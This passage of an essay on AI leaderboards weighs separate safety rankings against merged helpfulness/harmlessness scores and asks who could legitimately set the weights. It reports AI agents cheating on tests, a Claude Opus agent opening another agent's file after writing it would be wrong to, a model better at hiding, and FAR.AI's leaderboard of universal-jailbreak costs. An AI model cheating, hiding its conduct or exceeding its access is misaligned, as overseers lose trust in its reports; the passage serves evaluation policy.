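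However, fargento wants an extra column next to the capability scores, not a merged rating. That column would average only measures of bad behaviour. Someone can accept all of the essay's claims about attention and still want to keep helpfulness and harmlessness separate.

A separate safety ranking can matter through the market only if people see it, some of them pick a different model because of it, and developers care. Merging is meant to fix the first step, but that may not be the step that fails.

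### Do people see them?

Other publications do reprint preference rankings. In April 2026 a newsletter from the bank MUFG, *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), reprinted Arena's order under the heading "Global AI LM Rankings", with a note that the order came from users' prompts and votes. The list gave each model's rank and name, but not the scores that would show how close the models were, and it included nothing about safety.

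In the week Arena's Alignment Index opened, IT之家 began its regular report on Arena with a new leader in the agent ranking. The next week's report, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), began with the overall chat ranking and listed prices beside most of the scores. IT之家 also warned readers that the ranks reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

Arena's own layout makes its Alignment Index easy to overlook. On 22 November 2026, Arena's main chat page showed each leading model's score, cost per task and price, plus a chart of the models with the best score for the cost. The page had no alignment column, only a link to the Alignment Index in the menu.

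Gemini 3.8 Flash shows what a visitor can miss. It ranked 11th of 427 models on that page and was one of ten on the cost frontier. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it cheated in 62.8% of runs in Gray Swan's test of agents. That may not matter to someone who only wants a chat partner, but it probably should matter to anyone using the chat list to choose a cheap model for unsupervised work.

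Reporters do still cover separate safety results, so "ignored" is too strong. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench results reached the general press even though the center has no preference leaderboard to draw attention to them. On 22 September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported to a general Spanish-speaking audience that even the best model, OpenAI's Astra, had cheated 48.2% of the time. It also described a Claude Opus model that failed seven times to design a protein, found a file of another agent's designs, wrote that it would be wrong to look, and then opened the file. 24tv.ua ran the story in Ukrainian, crediting BioBioChile, and IT Brew covered newer results for American IT staff in October.

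CheatBench isn't the only example. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported how often named models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. Its launch report on GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), put a safety finding in the headline, saying OpenAI "admits" the model "is better at hiding".

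All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have counted how often the press quotes each kind of ranking, and an example of coverage is weak evidence of how many buyers read it. In these examples, though, IT之家 reports preference rankings week after week, with places gained and lost, while the safety stories read more like exposés. An exposé may reach more people on the day, but a buyer choosing a model two months later will find the preference rankings more easily.

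Specialists can miss safety rankings too. When fargento complained about the missing number, Petrova and Burden had been running a public alignment leaderboard for three months. Its first 24 models predated Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so it couldn't have supplied that number, but an essay on this subject didn't mention the leaderboard at all.

### Do people choose differently?

No published study seems to have measured whether a safety ranking changes which AI model people use. The blogger fargento claims to be willing to use a less capable model if it is more trustworthy. IT Brew asked what businesses should make of Claude Opus 5.5's 11% cheating rate on CheatBench, compared with 39% for the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3. But one blogger's stated intention and one journalist's question aren't evidence of how buyers behave. Research on colleges and hospitals is more useful, though its findings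 may not all apply to AI models.

Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, studied the college rankings in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. They used natural experiments, which are changes that researchers didn't arrange, to separate the effect of a ranking from the effect of a college's quality. When the magazine printed explicit ranks, a rise of one place increased a college's applications by one percentage point, which would presumably be about 200 more for a college with 20,000 applications.

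Luca and Smith's second finding is more relevant here: when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, the rankings had no effect on applications, even though readers still had the quality data and an explanation of how to calculate the ranks. Applicants apparently didn't calculate the ranks themselves, even for one of the largest purchases of their lives. Luca and Smith attribute the lack of effect to salience, which they define, in a line quoted by *Rethinking National University Rankings*, as "the simplicity of determining a given college's ranking".

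This finding supports ranking models rather than merging their scores. An alphabetical table of refusal rates would probably have little effect on readers. But a separate list that numbers the models from safest to least safe saves readers from working out the order themselves, so the finding gives no reason to expect them to ignore it once they see it. If anything, the finding is a reason for caution about composites, because if an operator publishes a merged rank with its parts underneath, readers may follow the rank and pass over the parts.

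Hospital patients also respond to ranks. In *Reacting to rankings*, Pope (2009) studied how patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, responded to the same magazine's list of America's best hospitals. Changes in rank shifted the average hospital's number of non-emergency Medicare patients by 5% from year to year. According to a summary by Healthcare Economist, a hospital specialty that rose one place within its state gained 6.8% more patients on average, with the largest effect for heart problems.

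Something else might have drawn those patients, such as a growing local population. Pope therefore checked emergency admissions, where patients have little say over which hospital they go to, and found that changes in rank had little effect. He also tried to separate the effect of rank from that of quality. *Start Spreading the News* explains that the estimates in an earlier draft of his paper included the magazine's continuous quality score as well as the rank, and that changes in rank still affected patients' choices.

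That last result probably applies to AI too. On Arena's November chat page, Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder both had 1,512 points but ranked third and fourth. If buyers behave like Pope's patients, the third-place model will gain some customers from its rank alone, even though its score is no higher. A safety ranking would also influence buyers, including when the scores are too close to justify a preference.

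Patients in Pope's study also followed rankings for particular specialties. A separate list can evidently guide people when it matches the decision they are making. That is encouraging for a safety ranking aimed at a specific group, such as companies that let agents read customers' emails.

Other differences weaken the comparison. An employee who has to use whatever model the company bought can't act on a ranking, just as an emergency patient can't. Companies can also try several models for a week before they commit, which nobody can do with colleges, so companies may rely less on published rankings. But changing models is much easier than changing colleges, so a new ranking could have a faster effect.

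The largest difference is who suffers from a bad choice. A patient who picks a poor heart surgeon bears the consequences, and so does a company that picks a dishonest agent. Most of fargento's examples are of this kind, such as a model that lies about whether a test passed. But a company loses little if its chosen model would also help a stranger make a nerve agent. For harms like that, buyers might choose the more helpful model even after reading and understanding the safety ranking.

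A merged rating could still influence those buyers, because they'd follow the headline without thinking about harm to strangers. The effect would last only as long as they trusted the headline. If they noticed that the top model kept refusing their requests, they could switch to a leaderboard that ranked by helpfulness alone. Neither the college study nor the hospital study tested this, since neither compared a merged ranking with two separate ones.

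### Do developers respond?

Developers respond strongly to preference ranks. Singh and colleagues called Chatbot Arena "the go-to leaderboard for ranking the most capable AI systems". Meta tested 27 private versions there before Llama 4, which suggests that the company also considered the ranking important. Nobody has reported a comparable effort to climb a safety ranking.

Launch material also treats capability and safety differently. When it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It also cited an outside ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next flagship, claimed "the best model for software engineering to date". But the safety documentation for Astra described the model as more robust to hidden instructions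 and less likely to take destructive actions than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting Anthropic's Opus 4.7 chart, two companies do this. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that companies usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a model with the version before it. Buyers can learn from this that a model has improved, but not whether it is safer than a competitor's. Companies do give safety space at launches, but usually without a comparison to competitors that they could lose.

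No developer appears to have cited Arena's Alignment Index in a launch since Arena opened it on 8 October. This observation is weak, because nobody has systematically counted launch posts and the index has been open for only a few months. The index also depends on real sessions, so a model may not have a score yet when its developer writes the announcement.

When an organisation doesn't mention a ranking, the reason is hard to infer. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) examined which rankings 240 MBA programmes showed on their websites. They found that the top schools were the least likely to show theirs and middling schools the most likely. Schools that did badly in U.S. News more often displayed a certification from the Princeton Review instead. Most schools that showed a rank presented it in a coarser form that made it look better. For example, a school in 19th place might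 claim to be in the "top 20".

AI developers with several separate safety rankings could do the same, quoting only those where their models did well. Grok's developer would have an obvious reason to quote the Alignment Index, where Grok 4.7 did well, and leave out CheatBench. This is a drawback of having many separate rankings, though companies could be just as selective among rival merged ratings.

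The lowest reported cheating rate on CheatBench fell from Astra's 48.2% in the September coverage to Opus 5.5's 11% by October, but this doesn't show that a public ranking caused the improvement. Arena had added Opus 5.5 to its coding rankings by 23 September, a day after Infobae's report, so Anthropic had already built the model when that report came out. Anthropic may have worked on cheating for its own reasons or because of earlier criticism.

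Fargento also wonders whether companies leave the alignment column blank because their numbers look bad and nobody wants to publish first. Outside testers such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety can avoid this problem because they can publish a comparison of competitors without waiting for a company to release one.

### Naming the worst performer

In a separate safety ranking, some model has to come last, an advantage that merging would weaken. FAR.AI made full use of this in July 2026. It broke known jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) into their components, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. Each model's score is the estimated cost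 of finding a universal jailbreak for it.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across every field tested, $24 for cyber alone |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that the costs apply to an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and that a model that held out isn't certified as safe. Even so, readers can understand "$58" or a last-place ranking without explanation.

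Giving harmlessness a small weight in a composite would make that message less clear. If an operator merged the invented models' scores with 20% of the weight on harmlessness, A, the least safe model on the list, would still be first, with 0.846 against B's 0.832. That headline ranking would now appear to be backed by a safety test.

We can put rough numbers on this by borrowing the college result and supposing that each place is worth 1% of a model's customers. Everything else here is invented:

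- In a merged rating with 20% on harmlessness, A keeps first place and loses nothing.
- In a merged rating with equal weights, A falls from first to fourth and loses 3%.
- On a separate safety list, A is four places from the top. If one buyer in ten reads the list, A loses 4% of that tenth, or 0.4% overall.

The separate list therefore has more effect than a composite that gives safety little weight, but much less than one that gives it a lot. A composite reaches every buyer, but safety changes the order only if its effective weight is large enough. A's developer also has more to lose than customers. Coming last in public may embarrass its staff, worry its investors or interest a regulator, whatever one buyer in ten does.

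FAR.AI is relying partly on that kind of pressure. Alongside the ranking, it published a minimum standard consisting of defences that other developers already use, and suggested that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. Procurement officers would then have to check the results even if the public ignored them. FAR.AI announced the ranking and the standard together with its first results, so it couldn't yet report whether any developer had responded.

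Naming the weakest model can help attackers choose a target, since FAR.AI expects those who fail with one model to try others. FAR.AI withheld some attacks, and some of the successful ones came from public forums, so its ranking may not help a determined attacker much. The operator of a ranking could reduce the risk further by warning the developer and delaying publication until the developer has had time to fix the problem.

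### Two ranks on one page

An operator can also print the safety rank beside the helpfulness rank, on the page people already visit. This is close to what fargento asked for. Readers wouldn't have to visit a separate page to see the safety rank, and the operator wouldn't have to choose a weight to combine the two. Model A's first place and last place would appear in the same row.

Arena's chat page already has columns for cost and price, so an alignment column would fit its layout. Filling that column would be harder, because the first Alignment Index had 27 models and the chat page lists 427, which would leave at least 400 cells blank. The index also measures agents, so it would fit better next to the agent ranking. The chat page would need a test of alignment in chat.

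AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* describes research on AI agents that combines several measures into one reliability score but reports safety separately, because the researchers are still changing how they measure it. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean that the harm stays limited when an agent fails. Their reason would apply to most safety tests today, and it doesn't rule out merging the scores later.

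The college study suggests that the second column should contain ranks and not just percentages. MUFG's list suggests that this could still fail, because a newsletter that copies the rank and the name can just as easily leave out the next column. The rows would also still be sorted by helpfulness, so "first" would still mean first for helpfulness. An operator could make the safety rank harder to drop by printing the two ranks as one label, such as "1st for helpfulness, 5th for safety", and using that label wherever it shares the results.

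A leaderboard could test whether displaying a separate safety rank changes which models people choose. Arena could show the rank to a random half of its visitors and compare which models each half went on to use. If the two halves chose differently, a second column would be enough to make safety affect choices, at least among those visitors. If they chose the same models, and a follow-up question showed that they had noticed the safety rank, inattention would not explain the result. A merged rating could still steer them towards safer models, even though they had already seen the safety results and decided not to act on them.

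## Who could legitimately set the weights?

Steering people who have seen the safety results and decided not to act on them needs more justification than informing people who missed them. The weight in a merged rating determines how strongly the headline influences people's choices. Whoever sets it decides, for everyone who follows that headline, how much usefulness is worth giving up to prevent a given amount of harm.

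### Why testing can't settle the weight

Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, Model B gives harmful help on 150 more than Model C, but it also scores 0.14 higher for helpfulness. Two people could accept both figures and still disagree about which model should rank first. Research could narrow the disagreement by showing how often people make such requests and what they do with the answers. But even if it showed that B's extra harmful answers lead to one more successful phishing attack per million conversations, somebody would still have to decide whether making those million conversations slightly better justifies the harm to the victim.

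Governments put numbers on trade-offs like this. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, a figure based largely on studies of how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. But those workers receive the pay and take the risk themselves. When a model rating trades harmlessness for helpfulness, the user gets the better answer and a stranger may lose money. Studies of the risks people accept for themselves don't establish what risks they may impose on others.

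Whoever sets the weights should have the authority to decide for the people affected, enough knowledge of the tests and the harms, independence from the companies being rated, and some accountability for mistakes. None of the obvious candidates has all four.

### The operator

The operator knows its own data best, and it has the same authority to set the weights as any publisher has over its own rankings. A magazine may rank cars however it likes, because readers can ignore it. This justification weakens as a ranking becomes harder to ignore, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) calls Arena's list the de facto scorecard for leading models.

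Arena says that the 25% weight in its factuality option respects the nuances of human preference while holding back unfactual models. It describes its own fact-checking as "very pedantic" and argues that someone would choose a short, entirely true answer over a detailed one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. Arena also wants to prevent unhelpful models from topping the list just because they never say anything false.

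Arena therefore justifies the weight by pointing to the results it wants to avoid at the two extremes. This is sensible, but it only rules out bad weights and doesn't identify a good one. Among the five invented models, any helpfulness weight from 0.09 to 0.76 keeps both reckless A and useless E out of first place, but B wins at some of those weights and C at others. Arena's exception for extremely high stakes would also cover many of the requests in a harmlessness test, so the 25% can't simply carry over.

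Independence is a bigger problem. In its January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) said it earned its revenue from paid evaluations for AI labs and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. Its annualized revenue passed $30 million in December and, according to The Next Web, reached $100 million by June. The Next Web also reports that labs routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models. Zhang (2025), in *LMArena*, a profile from the investment firm Contrary, describes AI model providers as LMArena's primary customers.

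None of this shows that Arena has chosen a weight to please a customer. The factuality option mostly helped OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) but hurt Google, so it didn't favour the three named companies as a group. However, 20% and 30% might both be defensible weights for harmlessness, and outsiders couldn't tell whether money had influenced the choice between them. Customers are also better placed to complain than the victims of a phishing attack. When Arena explained a recent change to its agent ranking, it wrote that it wanted "the community and our customers" to understand the change.

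### Expert panels

An operator could let specialists set the weights. *Drug Harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a one-day workshop where such a panel scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, nine to the user and seven to other people. The panel set the weights by swing weighting. For each kind of harm, members judged how much the difference between the least and most harmful drugs mattered compared with the differences on the other kinds.

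Alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug overall, with 72 points out of 100 against 55 for heroin. Crack cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine all scored higher than alcohol on harm to users alone, so alcohol's top ranking depended on how much weight the panel gave to harm to others.

Swing weighting would suit a leaderboard because it makes people consider the actual differences between models rather than how important safety sounds. Among the invented models, the best score exceeds the worst by 0.62 on helpfulness and 0.44 on harmlessness. If a panel valued these two improvements equally, the helpfulness weight would be 0.42 and C would rank first. If it valued the harmlessness improvement half as much as the helpfulness one, the weight would be 0.59 and B would rank first. The operator should fix the endpoints in advance, though, or the weight will change whenever a new model extends the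 range.

Experts know more than most people about how severe and how likely a harm is, but that doesn't give a chemist the authority to decide how much inconvenience everyone else should accept. Whoever picks the panel can also influence the answer by inviting more security specialists or more product designers. The drugs panel was independent of the British government. Most of its members belonged to a committee that David Nutt founded after the government dismissed him as its chief drugs adviser. But the panel had no authority, so the government was free to ignore its findings.

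### The people who vote

In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, compares taking part in Arena to taking part in a democracy and writes that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". If he is right, perhaps the votes should set the weights too.

An operator could do this by having graders score both answers in each comparison for helpfulness and safety, and then fitting

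log-odds that X wins = a × (X's lead in helpfulness) + b × (X's lead in safety)

The implied weight on helpfulness is a/(a + b). Suppose that a model that leads by 0.1 in helpfulness alone wins 60% of votes, while one that leads by 0.1 in safety alone wins 51%. The log-odds are 0.405 and 0.040, so the weight on helpfulness is 0.91, and A ranks first.

The fitting procedure finds the values of a and b that best predict the votes, so a composite that uses them approximates the preference ranking the operator already had. If voters care little about safety, safety will have little weight. If they prefer the less safe of two equally helpful answers, b will be negative and the composite will penalize harmlessness.

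Who gets to vote is another problem for the comparison with democracy. People who live under a law can usually vote on who makes it, but a stranger harmed by an answer has no vote on Arena. Arena also doesn't ask its voters how much safety should count, and someone annoyed by a refusal might still support a rule that rewards such refusals. The operator could improve on this by asking visitors about the rule directly, but people who don't visit the site would still have no say.

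### Letting readers choose

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) write in *Dynaboard* that "there is no single correct way to rank models". Their leaderboard platform, from Facebook AI and Stanford, let readers change the weights and re-rank the models. It covered tasks such as answering questions and detecting hate speech, and scored each model on performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Harmlessness is not one of these measures, but combining it with helpfulness raises the same problem of having no common unit.

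The Dynascore is a weighted average of a model's scores on several measures, all converted into units of performance. To find the exchange rate for a measure, the method sorts the models by performance, divides the gap in that measure by the gap in performance for each neighbouring pair, and averages the results, ignoring signs. By default, performance gets half of the weight and the other measures share the rest equally, though the people in charge of each task can set a different default.

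With helpfulness as the performance measure, the four neighbouring pairs of invented models give ratios of 3.13, 0.33, 2.13 and 0.10. These average 1.42, so the exchange rate is 1.42 points of harmlessness for one point of helpfulness. With equal weights, B scores 0.70 and C 0.68, whereas a plain 50/50 average puts C first. The conversion raises the weight on helpfulness from a nominal 0.50 to 0.59. If A's developer withdraws A, the exchange rate falls to 0.85 and C overtakes B. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores change when the list of models does, and call the default rates a starting point for readers to adjust.

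This is a bad starting point for safety, though, because the exchange rate reflects the trade-offs developers have made rather than the ones people want. If developers give up a lot of harmlessness for a little helpfulness, the rate rises and each point of harmlessness counts for less, so an industry that neglected safety would be penalized less for neglecting it.

The default weight of one half for performance has a better justification. Ma and colleagues feared that equal weights on all five measures would favour useless but efficient programs, and their results suggest they were right. One baseline program, much like model E, gave the most common answer whatever the input. It scored 100 for fairness and robustness, since altering the input never altered its output. On the sentiment task it beat FastText, a real classifier, by 57.9 to 57.4 overall, even though FastText led by 53 to 36 on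 performance.

The OECD's Better Life Index, which opened in 2011, lets visitors rate the importance of 11 topics, such as housing, income and health, from 0 to 5, and reorders the countries to match. The OECD doesn't endorse any one set of weights. A leaderboard could do the same with two sliders. Model A would rank first for a reader who gave 5 to helpfulness and 1 to harmlessness, B for one who gave 5 and 3, and C for one who gave 3 to each.

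Readers should set the weights when they alone bear the consequences, as when they decide how much speed or politeness matters to them. But harmlessness also affects other people. Someone who wants a model to write phishing emails could set the weight on harmlessness to 0, and the site would direct them to the model most useful for phishing.

Letting users choose their own weights doesn't settle the headline rating, because somebody still has to choose the default. The same formula, the Dynascore, can also leave the choice to the operator. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) recommends it for leaderboards of search systems for that reason.

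### Asking the wider public

A random sample of the public would include people who never use AI but could be harmed by it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to consult such a sample about an AI model's behaviour. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, income and region. On a website called Polis, the participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

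The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The public's model showed less social bias than a similar model trained on Anthropic's principles, and people rated the two about equally helpful and harmless.

This shows that a developer can use public input without ruining a model, but the method was designed to find agreement on principles, not to decide how much harmlessness a gain in helpfulness is worth. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be helpful and should not cause harm, and still disagree about B and C. Anthropic and its partner also kept some control, since they wrote the opening statements, removed unsuitable ones and turned the results into training material. All the participants were American.

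*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, reports how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses from 21 models in about 8,000 conversations. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. LLaMA-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some regional samples were small, so part of this may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat one country's panel as representative of everyone.

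Participants in PRISM also rated how important qualities such as safety and helpfulness were to them. An operator shouldn't use these ratings as weights because, as the OECD handbook notes, saying that something is important is different from saying what you'd give up for it. A public panel would need to see the trade-off, for example 150 fewer harmful answers per 1,000 in exchange for a stated loss of useful ones.

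The operator must then combine the replies. Suppose five panel members choose helpfulness weights of 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The mean is 0.57, which puts B first, and the median is 0.50, which puts C first. If everyone prefers weights closer to their own, the median would win a majority vote against any other weight. It is also harder to manipulate, because the member who chose 0.90 could raise the mean by claiming to want 1.00, but this wouldn't change the median.

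A well-run panel probably has the best claim to decide how much weight harms to strangers get. But it needs experts to explain those harms, and it has little accountability after it disbands.

### Regulators

Unlike the other candidates, a regulator has a legal mandate to protect people who have no say in setting the weights. Courts can review its decisions, and voters can eventually replace the government behind it. In China, regulators already set numerical limits for AI services.

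Governments usually have a mandate to regulate what companies may sell, not how a private publisher ranks legal products. In the United States, a law that dictated a leaderboard's weights would probably face a free speech challenge. A government's authority also ends at its border, while the leaderboard is global. China's safety standard counts harming the national image as a risk, so an answer that criticizes the government could be a safety failure there and a good answer elsewhere. An operator that used government-set weights would have to publish a separate ranking for each country or apply one country's weights to everyone.

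Governments may also have an interest in how their own country's AI companies rank. Regulators seem better suited to setting rules for how operators choose weights than to choosing the weights.

### Giving each model its best weights

Another approach avoids choosing any common weight. Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting, which the OECD handbook describes for country indexes, scores each competitor with the weights that suit it best. For a model with helpfulness h and harmlessness s, the score is the largest value of

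u × h + v × s

where u and v can't be negative and no model on the list may score above 1 with the same u and v. A developer can't complain that the weights were unfair to its model, because any other permitted weights would give it the same score or a lower one.

The method hardly ranks the invented models. A can be scored entirely on helpfulness and E entirely on harmlessness, so each scores 1. B and C also score 1 with weights in between. Only D scores lower, at 0.95. A program that refused every request would also score 1, because its helpfulness of zero would have no weight.

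Limits on the weights help. If helpfulness must have between 40% and 60% of the weight, B and C still score 1 and D stays at 0.95, but A drops to 0.94 and E to 0.84. Somebody still has to choose those limits. The method is fair to developers, but a harmlessness score is meant to protect other people.

### Limits on whoever decides

Since no candidate is fully qualified to set the weights, an operator would do better to divide the work. Experts could describe the harms, a public panel could judge the trade-off, and the operator could do the calculations. Procedure can limit the damage if any of them makes a mistake.

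Credit rating agencies are a useful precedent because the companies they rate often pay them. EU law requires an agency to publish a material change to its methods in advance, explain its reasons and take comments for a month. The agency must also show a company its rating at least a full working day before publication, so the company can point out factual errors.

A leaderboard could announce its weights in advance and allow appeals. Announcing a weight early does little to help developers cheat, unlike announcing test questions. The operator should fix the weight before it sees the scores, so that it can't choose one based on who wins. Appeals should cover errors of fact, such as a safe answer that a grader marked as harmful, and should go to someone outside the team that sells evaluations. People other than developers should be able to appeal, or the process will correct only mistakes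 that hurt developers.

Published weights at least let outsiders check the arithmetic. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists every weight in the latest version of its Intelligence Index, down to 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination on one knowledge test. The four main areas (knowledge work, coding, science and general) get 25% each. Readers also need the reasons for this even split to judge whether it is appropriate.

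The operator can also show how much the ranking depends on the weight. Along with the range over which each model ranks first, it can report each model's best and worst rank across the weights that reasonable people chose. If the operator sets aside the highest and lowest of the five panel members' answers, the helpfulness weight runs from 0.45 to 0.70:

| Model (invented) | Best rank | Worst rank |
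|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

C ranks first at the median weight but fourth at the top of this range, while B never ranks lower than second. Panel members who can't agree on a weight might still agree that B is the safer recommendation.
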